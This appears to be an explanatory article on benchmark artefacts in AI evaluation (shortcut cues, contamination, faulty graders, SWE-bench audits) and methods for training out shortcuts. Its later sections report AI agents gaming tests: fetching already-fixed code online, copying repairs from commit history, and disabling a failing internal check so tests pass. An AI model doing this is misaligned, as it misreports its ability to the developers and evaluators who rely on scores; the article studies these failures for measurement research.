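# Evaluation artefacts that persist after they are known

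## What an evaluation artefact is and what it means for one to persist

An evaluation artefact is a feature of a test that changes the score without reflecting the ability the test is meant to measure. Examples include a word that gives away the answer, a leaked answer key, and a marking program that fails correct work. Researchers who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems have documented many such artefacts in published work, and some continued to distort scores, or how people interpreted them, after publication.

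### Benchmarks, graders and SWE-bench

Most AI models today learn from examples, which together make up the training set. During training, a program adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until the output fits the examples. Developers then check the model on a test set, a collection of items they kept out of training. A benchmark is a test set that many groups use, and a rule for scoring the answers. The score is usually the fraction of items the model gets right. The grader is the program, person or other model that marks each answer right or wrong.

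Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. They treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for a "phenomenon", the thing people want to know about. In GSM8K, for instance, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer. They use "construct validity", a term from psychological testing, for how well a score supports a claim about the phenomenon. Artefacts weaken construct validity, and automatic grading can too, because it draws designers towards whatever a machine can easily score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes this risk in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators.

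The running example is SWE-bench, a benchmark that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and discuss faults in it. They started with about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 popular projects written in Python, and kept only those that resolved a reported issue, changed the project's tests, and made at least one failing test pass. That left 2,294 items.

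For each item, the model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, which is a list of edits to the code. The grader applies the patch and runs tests the model has not seen. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, and the others check that the patch broke nothing else. The item counts as solved only if every test passes. Claude 2, the best model in the original paper, solved 1.96% of the items.

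In 2024 OpenAI asked software engineers to screen 1,699 of the problems and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score on that subset had reached 80.9% by February 2026. The research group Epoch AI describes the subset as mostly a test of fixing simple bugs in a few well-known projects, which is much narrower than "software engineering".

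### Cues, leaks and faulty graders

A cue is a surface feature of an input that happens to predict the right answer. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examined a popular collection of real and fake news articles. All 21,417 real articles came from Reuters, and the 23,481 fake ones came from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The string "(Reuters)" appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. A program that only searched for this string would therefore label about 99.6% of the collection correctly without being able to tell a true report from a false one.

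A model that relies on a cue has learned a shortcut. The term "shortcut learning" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which used it to group failures that others had called dataset bias or the Clever Hans effect. The paper defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. In its simplest demonstration, a small neural network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could also sort new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned to use position rather than shape.

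An ordinary test set could not have exposed this, because designers usually make one by splitting a single collection at random, so any cue in the training part is also in the test part. Verma found the same pattern in news. Models trained on the collection scored close to perfect on held-out articles from it, but their AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57 on LIAR, a separate set of fact-checked political statements. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random fake item above a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5.

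Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. SWE-bench is exposed to it because its problems come from public code, which many developers train models on. OpenAI gave its model GPT-5.2 one task's number and a fragment of the issue text, with no access to the code. The model produced the human-written repair, including the exact condition that the repair adds. A pass on that task could therefore come from recall, skill, or both.

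In a run-time leak, the model hasn't memorised the answer but can find it during the test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found cases in its own logs from SWE-bench Verified. It had left internet access on so that models could install the software they needed. In two tasks, OpenAI's o3 used the connection to fetch a newer version of the code that already contained the bug fix. Because the leak happens during the test, it can affect a benchmark written after the model's training ended.

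Two cases in 498 tasks is a very small effect, but its size depends heavily on the model and the set-up. Jain reran SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same type, with the code history sealed and web access restricted (*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, 2026). The score of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

Hamin and Edelman call this problem solution contamination in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (2025), while Wang, Zhang and colleagues call it search-time contamination in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026). Wang and colleagues distinguish degrees of it by whether a search turns up only a link to the benchmark, a page with the text of the question, or a page with both question and answer.

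A faulty grader can reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. One SWE-bench Verified item asks for a change to a tool that draws diagrams of code. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a patch that makes the requested change but gives its function another name fails. CAISI found the opposite error in five tasks, where the model o4-mini passed the tests without a workable repair. In one of them, the code was crashing because an internal check failed, and the model switched the check off.

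Grading errors can be large. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, where the grader had marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after the company fixed this and other faults. Some of the rise came from a less restrictive scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools) introduced at the same time, so the figures do not show how much came from correcting the grader.

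### What a cue does to a score

Take a test in which every item has two possible answers. A model knows the answer to 40% of the items and guesses on the rest, and half of its guesses are right. Its score is

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.70.

Now suppose that 30% of the items contain a cue, spread evenly over the items the model knows and those it does not, and that the model has learned to follow it. It gets all of those items right and performs as before on the other 70%:

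0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.79.

If the model knows the answers to a share *k* of the items and the cue reveals the answers to a share *c*, the score is *c* + (1 − *c*)(1 + *k*)/2.

The nine points that the cue adds to the score become an 18-point error in the estimate of what the model knows. With no cue, a score of *s* on a two-option test implies that the model knows a fraction 2*s* − 1 of the items. A reader unaware of the cue would therefore take 0.79 to mean that the model knows 58% of the material, when it knows 40%. The cue can also reverse a ranking. A second model that knows half the items and ignores the cue scores 0.75, which places it below the first model even though it knows more.

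Suppose a researcher now discovers the cue and publishes it. The model still knows 40% of the items, the cue still reveals the answers to 30%, and the score stays at 0.79 until somebody changes the test or the model. If the benchmark's owners delete the affected items or rewrite them without the cue, the model scores 0.70. If the model's developers retrain it to stop following the cue, it scores 0.70 on the original test. If nobody does either, a reader can still correct the score by hand: (0.79 − 0.30) / 0.70 = 0.70.

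Correction by hand is the easiest of these remedies but the least reliable, because it depends on knowing which items contain the cue. If the model had known the answers to all the affected items anyway, the cue would have added nothing and the raw score would have been 0.70. If it would otherwise have guessed on all of them, the raw score would have been 0.85. Knowing that 30% of a test contains a cue is therefore not enough to work out how much to subtract from a particular model's score. Verma argues that neither a larger model nor more data of the same kind removes this sort of bias, and that only a change to the data or to the way of testing does.

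### Where an artefact persists, and who knows about it

An artefact persists when it still has an effect after somebody has identified it. It can persist in the model, in the test set, in a field's habits, or in readers' judgement of the result. "Known" means something different in each case, and fixing the artefact in one place may not fix it in the others.

The shortcut persists in the model after researchers and developers learn of it, because publishing a paper does not change the parameters set in training. Deleting the affected items from the test does not change them either. The model above would then score 0.70 without help from the cue, but it would still follow the cue wherever it appeared. On a test where the cue pointed to the wrong answer in 30% of the items, the same model would score 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49, slightly worse than tossing a coin.

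Geirhos and colleagues make the same point with a story about rats, which is a colleague's recollection rather than a published experiment. The rats seemed to find their way through a maze by telling apart subtle shades of colour, despite their poor colour vision. In fact, they were smelling the paint. The experimenters' discovery did not affect the rats, whose apparent ability disappeared only when the experimenters controlled for smell. A person can describe the cue in words to a language model, unlike to a rat, but experiments are needed to find out whether the model then stops relying on it.

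In the test set, the flaw itself persists, whether it is a cue, an exposed answer or a bad grading rule, until the maintainers repair it and the repair reaches the copies in use. In 9% of the 731 test runs that Jain's audit covered, Opus 4.8 Max searched the code history supplied with the task and took the later fix from it. The maintainers of SWE-bench had already removed later history from their own files, but the copies used in these runs were older than the repair. Flaws can also pass from one benchmark to another. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 42.6% reused data from existing ones, and a new test built this way can inherit a cue that its developers never looked for.

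An artefact persists in the field when people go on running the benchmark, reporting its scores and drawing conclusions from them. Whoever audited the benchmark knows about the flaw, as do some of the groups reporting scores, but a person comparing two numbers in a product announcement may not. The news collection remains among the most used for its task, and studies routinely report results above 0.98 on it, although earlier research had shown that detectors based on writing style perform worse once style no longer correlates with truth. A field can also drop a benchmark while its file stays unchanged. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, after an audit found faulty tests and contamination, and urged other developers to do the same.

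Lastly, an artefact can persist in the judgement of someone who has heard about it and understood the warning. A reader may accept that a cue inflated the 0.79 and still think that model is the stronger one, much as the lines in a visual illusion still look unequal to someone who has just measured them.

The judge may also be a language model that grades other models' answers, known as an LLM judge. Suppose such a judge favours long answers, and its operator adds an instruction to disregard length. In one sense the judge has now been warned, because the instruction is part of its input. But its parameters have not changed, and the operator can tell whether the instruction had any effect only by checking the judge's verdicts on answers of different lengths.

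## How models learn shortcuts and why they are hard to train out

A model learns a shortcut because following the cue lowers its error on the training set. Standard training minimises average error on that set, which does not distinguish a rule that holds everywhere from one that holds only in the training data. Researchers can reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut by changing the data or the training objective, but most tested methods require some knowledge of the cue.

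### A worked example with two features

One example is a task with two equally common labels, +1 and −1, and two features that are also either +1 or −1. The real feature matches the label in 80% of cases, in this collection and any other. The cue matches it in 95% of cases, but only in this collection. For a given label, the errors in the two features are independent.

Logistic regression, one of the simplest learning methods, gives each feature a weight and adds up the results:

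*s* = *w*₁ × cue + *w*₂ × real feature

The model answers +1 if *s* is positive and −1 if it is negative, with more confidence the further *s* is from zero. Training starts with both weights at zero and adjusts them to reduce the average of the loss ln(1 + e^(−*ys*)), where *y* is the correct label. The loss is small when *s* is far from zero and has the same sign as *y*.

The size of the gradient shows how fast the loss falls as a weight grows. At zero weights it is half the average product of the feature and the label, which is +1 when they match and −1 when they do not:

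cue: ½ × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.45

real feature: ½ × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.30

The cue's weight therefore grows one and a half times as fast at first. With enough data, each weight settles at the logarithm of the odds that its feature is right, which is ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 ≈ 2.94 for the cue and ln(0.80/0.20) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39 for the real feature. Because the cue's weight is larger, the cue determines the answer whenever the two disagree.

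| Features that match the label | Share of the benchmark | Share where the cue is random | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 76% | 40% | Right |
| Only the cue | 19% | 10% | Right |
| Only the real feature | 4% | 40% | Wrong |
| Neither | 1% | 10% | Wrong |

The model scores 95% on the benchmark and 50% on data where the cue is random. A model that used only the real feature would score 80% on both. More training data of the same kind would not help, because the shortcut already scores as high on this benchmark as any rule based on these two features can.

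### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

In this example the model favours the cue because it is more accurate. Neural networks can also favour a feature because it is easier to extract, even when it is less accurate. This tendency is known as simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs. One feature in their artificial data predicted the label with 95% accuracy from a single cut-off. Each of the other features predicted the label perfectly, but the two labels alternated in seven bands across the range of its values, so a network had to learn six boundaries to use it.

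The networks scored about 95% on new data. When the researchers scrambled the simple feature, accuracy fell to about 50%, so the networks were not using the perfect features. They could have learned those features, since the same networks reached 100% when the simple feature was absent from training. In another test, a network relied on one simple feature and ignored 249 complex ones that were just as accurate. Averaging several independently trained networks did not solve the problem, because each relied on the same simple feature.

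These datasets are constructed, and the extreme result may not carry over to ordinary ones. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of that result for small networks trained on data that a single straight boundary can separate. The paper also reports that networks trained on real photographs depended on only a few directions of variation in the input.

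This happens partly because a feature learned early leaves less error for other features to correct. Suppose the cue in the worked example has reached its final weight of 2.94 while the real feature's weight is still zero. The model now gives the right answer a probability of 95% in most cases, and the real feature's gradient has fallen from 0.30 to 0.057. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation", in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

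In the worked example, starvation only delays learning of the real feature, whose weight eventually reaches ln 4 however strong the cue is. The shortfall can become permanent if training also penalises large weights, as it often does. With a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the squared weights, the real feature's weight settles at about 0.90 beside a useless cue, but at about 0.58 beside the 95% cue.

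*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified network with two interacting features of unequal strength. It proposes spectral decoupling, which replaces the penalty on the network's weights with a penalty on the size of its outputs. This discourages the network from becoming very confident from one feature alone. The method doesn't require anyone to identify the shortcut, but it also can't distinguish the real feature from the shortcut.

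### A cue spread through a whole corpus

In ISOT, the news collection that Verma audited, the cue is a whole style of writing. Verma mainly used simple models that give each word or pair of words a weight. The audit reports F1, a score between 0 and 1 that is high only if a model finds most of the fake articles and rarely flags real ones.

A model given only each article's subject label, and none of its text, scored a perfect 1.000. Real articles are labelled "politicsNews" or "worldnews" and fake ones carry six other labels, so the label alone is enough to tell them apart. With the subject field excluded, a model given the title and body scored 0.9935, but 19.4% of the test articles in that set-up also appeared word for word in the training set. Removing duplicates and the name of the Reuters agency lowered the score to 0.9814.

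All three leaks were real, but closing them made little difference. Verma then deleted the words with the heaviest weights, and the model still scored 0.960 without the top 100 and 0.926 without the top 1,000. The deleted words included "said" and the names of weekdays, which are typical of agency reports, and "video" and "getty", which are typical of web pages. A model trained on only 543 articles reached 0.933, which also suggests that the signal is easy to find.

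A cue spread across many words can survive the deletion of some of them because the rest still point to the same label. If 101 words each point to the right label 60% of the time, independently of one another, a majority vote among them is right about 98% of the time. If 50 of them are deleted, a vote among the remaining 51 is still right about 93% of the time. Removing the signal would mean deleting much of the article, including whatever evidence of truth it contains.

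The collection also has no examples that separate style from truth. Because Reuters wrote all the real articles and none of the fake ones, "true" and "written by Reuters" describe the same articles. A model makes the same number of training errors whichever rule it follows. Verma suggests building collections that include both true and false articles from the same publisher, for instance by using an outlet's retracted or corrected articles.

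The audit trained models on some subjects and tested them on others to see how well the learned rule applied to new subjects. The best simple model's F1 fell from 0.991 to 0.807. Much of that drop came from a change in the share of fake articles, which was 46% in the ordinary test set and 12% in the new one. With the original share restored, F1 was 0.943. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks fake articles above real ones, fell by 5.2 points.

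DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, did better than the simple model on the ordinary test, with an F1 of 0.9993. On new subjects, its average precision fell by 12.9 points. Its F1 was 0.26 because it labelled almost everything fake, and rose to 0.689 when the original mix was restored. The validation score, which developers use to choose between versions of a model, was 0.9995 and did not reveal the failure. Five repeat runs showed the same pattern, but they all used one small model with standard settings, so they do not establish that more capable models always lose more.

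Splitting the articles by date revealed almost nothing, because the publishers' styles had barely changed. The models ranked the political statements in LIAR at close to chance, and no model matched the 56% accuracy of always answering "real". LIAR statements average 18 words or word fragments, compared with 415 for ISOT articles, so the change in length may explain some of that failure.

### Training against a known cue

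Most methods for training out a shortcut need examples in which the cue points to the wrong label. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided the training data into groups by label and cue. In their Waterbirds dataset, the cue is the background. Most images show waterbirds against water or landbirds against land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Their method, group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss, instead of the average loss over all examples.

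In the worked example, the groups would be the 95% of cases where the cue is right and the 5% where it is wrong. Any weight on the cue helps one group and hurts the other, so group DRO sets that weight to zero and leaves the weight on the real feature at ln 4. The model then scores 80% whether or not the cue is reliable. But its score on the original benchmark has fallen from 95% to 80%, so anyone who chooses models by that score will prefer the one with the shortcut.

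Group DRO did not work well on large networks at first. A network that can memorise its training data has almost no loss in any group, so group DRO has little left to reduce. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare, standard training and group DRO both had 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. Stopping training early, before the network had memorised the examples, raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 88.3%, but its average accuracy was three points lower than that of standard training.

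Group DRO requires researchers to identify the cue and label its value for every training example. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network in the ordinary way and then replaced only its last layer, which combines the features found by earlier layers into an answer. They trained the new layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group, so they needed group labels only for that set and the data used for tuning.

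The table gives their comparison of the methods. The main figures are accuracy on the worst group, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | Task | Cue | Standard training | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 74.9% (98.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) | 92.9% (94.2%) |
| CelebA | Hair colour | Gender | 46.9% (95.3%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 88.3% (91.3%) |
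| MultiNLI | Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 65.9% (82.8%) | 77.7% (81.4%) | 74.7% (82.1%) |
| CivilComments | Toxicity of a comment | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6% (92.1%) | 69.9% (88.9%) | 70.1% (87.2%) |

Both methods raised the worst group's accuracy on all four datasets but lowered average accuracy. Last-layer retraining did about as well as group DRO with far less labelling, which suggests that the networks had already learned the real features but gave them too little weight.

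Kirichenko and colleagues found more direct support for this by training a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. It scored 38.4% on the worst group of ordinary test images, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. This suggests a less severe problem than Shah and colleagues found, whose networks seemed to ignore complex features entirely. When Kirichenko and colleagues ran a similar experiment with handwritten digits as the cue, they could often recover the harder feature from inside networks that made no visible use of it. Recovery was poor when the cue always matched the label and the real feature was much harder, as with photographs of cars and trucks.

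Retraining only the last layer also has less effect on biases spread through the whole network. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, tend to classify objects by texture. When an image's shape and texture suggested different objects, a standard network chose the object that matched the shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while a network with all its layers trained on those images reached 81.4%.

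### Counterfactual examples and multiple shortcuts

If the data contain too few exceptions, researchers can make them. A counterfactual example is a copy of a training item with the cue changed and the label kept, such as the same bird on a different background. In the worked example, adding a copy of every item with the cue reversed would make the cue right exactly half the time, and its weight would fall to zero. Researchers don't have to label the cue in each item, but they do have to know what it is and be able to change it without affecting the real feature. This is easy when the cue is a pasted background and very hard when it is a news agency's style.

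*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) tested such methods on images with two cues. Models trained on its UrbanCars dataset classify cars as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. The background matches the type of car in 95% of training images, and so does a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Standard training gave 97.6% accuracy on images with the same mix of cues as the training set. Accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background didn't match the car, 11.2 points lower when only the object didn't, and 69.2 points lower when neither did.

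For images where both cues were unusual, a counterfactual method called CF+F reduced the drop from 69.2 to 19.4 points. It eliminated the drop for unusual objects but slightly increased the drop for unusual backgrounds, to 16.0 points.

Methods that used labels for only one cue had a much larger side effect. With background labels, group DRO reduced the background drop to 4.2 points but increased the object drop from 11.3 to 26.9. With object labels, it almost eliminated the object drop but doubled the background drop, from 15.4 to 31.4. Last-layer retraining showed the same pattern more weakly. With labels for both cues, group DRO reduced both drops, but its accuracy on the usual mix fell by six points.

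Li and colleagues leave a theory of this effect to later work, but adding a second 95% cue to the worked example reproduces the basic pattern. Standard training gives each cue a weight of 2.94. If one cue misleads, the two cancel out and the real feature determines the answer, so accuracy is 80%. If both mislead, accuracy is zero. If developers then train out the first cue, the model relies on the second no more than before, since its weight is still 2.94, but nothing cancels it when it misleads. The model now errs exactly when the second cue misleads, so accuracy in cases where only that cue misleads falls from 80% to zero.

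Several methods try to avoid labels by inferring the cue from the mistakes of a briefly trained model. The cue they infer depends on how long that model was trained. After one pass through the UrbanCars data, a standard network's answers mostly followed the background, and after a second pass they followed the object slightly more often. EIIL, one such method, increased the object drop when it used the first-pass network and the background drop when it used the second-pass network. Spectral decoupling halved the drop for images with both cues unusual, to 36.1 points, but made almost no difference on ImageNet.

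The researchers' own method had the best overall result on UrbanCars. It trains a separate last layer for each type of altered image and combines these layers. Accuracy dropped by 2.1 points with an unusual background, 2.7 with an unusual object and 5.9 with both. The method still requires a list of the cues and a way to alter each one.

### Shortcuts in large models

Larger models and larger training sets have weakened some shortcuts without removing them. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they added a similar watermark to every test image, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The largest models they tested lost three to five percentage points.

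Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) provide the most direct recent evidence for language models in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*. They tested eight models on MultiNLI, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The people who wrote the items often used words such as "not" and "never" in contradictions, and researchers have known about this cue since 2018.

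The experiment deleted all the nouns from the items and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained. The seven models that answered directly kept between 36% and 70% of it on MultiNLI. They kept between 14% and 29% on ANLI, which has fewer cues because people wrote its items to fool strong models. Size made little difference. The OLMo 3 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters kept 68% and 70% on MultiNLI.

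MultiNLI is old and widely copied, so the models might have memorised it. The researchers therefore tested them on new items, some in the style of MultiNLI and others without its best-known cues. With the nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their advantage on the MultiNLI-style items than on the others. When the researchers instead left only nouns and verbs, which removed the negation words, all seven models tested kept more of their advantage on the other items. Memorisation cannot explain this pattern, though the new items were few and most had been checked by a single volunteer.

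This does not mean that the models depend on the cue when they can read the whole item, because deleting the nouns forces a model to work with what is left. All eight scored between 93% and 98% on intact items without the cues. Unlike the model in the worked example, these models seem able to do the task and also to have learned the shortcut. An ordinary MultiNLI score cannot show which of the two produced an answer. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept similar shares on MultiNLI and ANLI (43% and 38%), but it too did better on the new items with cues.

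Shortcuts can also affect what a language model states as fact. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that misleading associations in training text produce errors that models, including larger ones, repeat consistently and with high confidence. Detectors that look for hesitation or inconsistency miss these errors. Models can also learn shortcuts during fine-tuning, when developers train an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a way to find and remove these shortcuts without labels for the cue, and reports better results than earlier methods.

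A system can acquire a shortcut while the model's parameters stay fixed. Developers now use AI agents to improve a model's scaffold, and keep the edits that raise its benchmark score. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how such edits can exploit a benchmark's format. In OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury documents, 95.2% of the lines that state a unit come directly before a table. About 58% of the questions mention a scale such as millions. An instruction to look for units just above tables could therefore help on many of them, including questions held out to check for overfitting.

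CHASE applies the idea of counterfactual examples to the format. One agent edits the scaffold, while another searches for changes to the format that leave the questions and answers intact but reduce the improvement from those edits. Later edits must keep their gains under those format changes too. The designers don't need to name the cue in advance, but they must specify which parts of the format are irrelevant to the task.

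CHASE reached 38.3% accuracy on an artificial benchmark with its known shortcuts removed, compared with 18.3% for an earlier method, HarnessEvolve. On 21 difficult tasks from SWE-bench Pro, changing the format cut HarnessEvolve's improvement from 8.6 to 3.8 points and CHASE's from 11.4 to 10.5. HarnessEvolve's loss amounts to only about one task, so the artificial benchmark provides the stronger evidence.

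## How test answers leak into models, how long they last and how leaks are detected

A leaked answer helps a model on one item, unlike a shortcut, which helps across a whole benchmark. Strong evidence shows that models pick up leaked answers both in training and during tests. The evidence on how many points contamination adds is much weaker, because most detection methods show only that a model has seen an item, which it might have solved anyway.

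### Routes into the training data

Developers train language models largely on text that programs collect from the web, so test answers leak most directly through copies of the benchmark on public pages. Medical exam questions, for instance, spread through exam-preparation sites, forums and code-sharing sites. Wang and colleagues found that a web-searching agent retrieved a page with both the question and the answer for about a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older benchmark based on medical exams, and for about 1% of those in the newer MedXpertQA. Programs that collect training text can reach the same pages.

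Benchmarks made from existing material can leak even if nobody copies the benchmark. The repairs in SWE-bench, for example, are also part of later versions of each project's code, and release notes may describe them, so a developer could delete every copy of SWE-bench from its training data and still train on the answers. Some items also contain their own answer. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual check by Aleithan and colleagues, who found the solution in the issue text or comments for 32.67% of successful patches.

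Paraphrases are harder to find than exact copies. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes one common way to clean training data, which is to look for any run of 13 words or word fragments that also occurs in the test. A copy with every thirteenth word changed contains no such run, and neither does a translation. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) lists tools that use MinHash, a looser comparison that picks out documents with many short pieces in common. MinHash catches light edits but can miss a free rewording. Training on new cases that resemble a test, such as a safety test, leaves no copied text to find.

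### Canary strings

A canary string is a long random string that benchmark creators put in their files so that model developers can search their training data for it and discard any document that contains it. Every task in BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, contains one. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, many later benchmarks included the BIG-bench string in their files so that developers would filter them out even without having heard of them.

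The filter only works on copies that carry the marker. Someone who pastes a question into a forum, translates it or discusses it in an article may leave out the marker, and the filter then keeps that page. The marker also can't protect material that was public before the benchmark existed. SWE-bench could include a marker in its own files, but not in the code and release notes of the projects it drew on.

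Some text marked with a canary string also ends up in training data. The post reports that GPT-4, Claude Opus 3, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the later Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 could all reproduce the BIG-bench canary string. Google uses methods other than canary string filtering to remove benchmark text.

A canary string can also help detect leaks, since no model could produce it by chance. But people have quoted the BIG-bench string in blog posts about evaluation, so a model that reproduces it may not have trained on the tasks. Failing to reproduce the string doesn't rule out a leak either, because the training data may include copies of the tasks without it.

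### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The audit that led OpenAI to drop SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 looked for contamination as well as faulty tests. OpenAI had first noticed signs of contamination in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible.

One of them concerns Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The hidden tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django might have added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and included a plan to implement it because hidden tests would check new behaviour. Django's release notes describe the parameter under version 4.1, so the model's training data could have included it without including a copy of the benchmark.

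OpenAI then searched for contamination across the whole benchmark. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the task number, description, human-written repair and tests. GPT-5 questioned three other models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) to draw out what they had memorised. It had 15 turns and could change its questions, the target model's instructions or the opening words of the target's reply.

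After each turn, a judge model rated how much new task-specific information had appeared and labelled the contamination on a scale from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 knew the answers, so another judge checked the strong cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given too much away. OpenAI's staff reviewed the published examples by hand.

All three models reproduced details that they are very unlikely to have guessed. Given only a task number, Gemini 3 Flash produced parts of the task description and the repair, including a new pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function changed in a repair to the astronomy library Astropy, and quoted a comment from the code word for word. Even detailed recall may not produce a working answer. GPT-5.2 recalled the exact condition in a repair to Django's login code but put it too early in the function, where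 it would block some valid logins.

The audit showed that each model had seen at least some of the problems and solutions. OpenAI did not report how many tasks showed strong contamination, or how many points contamination added to any score. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 near-impossible tasks only because of leaks, then leaks on those tasks added 6.2 percentage points to its score on the 500-task benchmark. The total effect could be higher if leaks also helped on ordinary tasks, or lower if some of the 31 solutions were good guesses. OpenAI's conclusion that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark is plausible, but the audit did not measure this.

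### How much familiarity is worth

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closest to a measurement in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They first confirmed that models had been exposed to the tasks by revealing each task description piece by piece while human judges checked the model's responses for details it had not yet received. Every model they tested showed clear signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled part of the patch or the tests on more than 18%.

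They then disguised the tasks by rewording the issues, renaming files, functions and classes, reordering definitions, and rewriting code near the fault so that it looked different but behaved the same. A class called `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. The fault and the tests that a patch had to pass did not change.

On the full benchmark, DeepSeek-v4-Flash fell from 72.8% to 66.8%, GPT 5.1 from 44.6% to 36.2%, and GPT-5.4-mini from 46.8% to 35.6%. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite fell 14.4 points, but it ran only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. The new names caused most of the drop in scores, while rewording the issue made little or no difference.

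The disguise might simply make the code harder to work with. To check this, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release, and it solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because with so few solved tasks, a loss in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, which random variation could easily hide.

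The drop of 6 to 11 points also isn't an exact measure of leaked answers. A programmer who knows Django well would slow down too if someone renamed everything in it, and that knowledge is a legitimate part of the skill. In one Django task, the agent needed 37 steps with the familiar names and 217 with the new ones, but submitted the same patch. The method would also miss any case where a model recognised a disguised issue and remembered how its repair worked.

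### Copied fixes in SWE-bench Pro

In its February audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same probing method had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in that benchmark, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation because of faulty tasks.

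But models could look up the repairs. Each task came in a container, a packaged copy of the project and the software it needs. The container included the project's full history of commits, or saved changes, and one of the later commits was the repair. A model could copy it or, if the network was open, download the repaired code from GitHub.

This had happened before on SWE-bench, where a model called IQuest-Coder beat much larger competitors until a developer noticed that it could read future commits, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. On SWE-bench Pro, Datacurve, a company that makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had read the fix from the commit history in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed, while most models had not (ProPakistani, *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to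 Get Higher Scores*, 2026).

The web was an even larger source of leaked answers in Jain's audit, where Opus 4.8 Max found the published fix online in 57% of its runs. Some agents searched because they saw signs in their environment that a fix existed. In a task from a related benchmark, an agent tried to reproduce a fault in the program jq, but the installed copy already contained the repair. The agent concluded that someone had already fixed the fault and searched for the fix.

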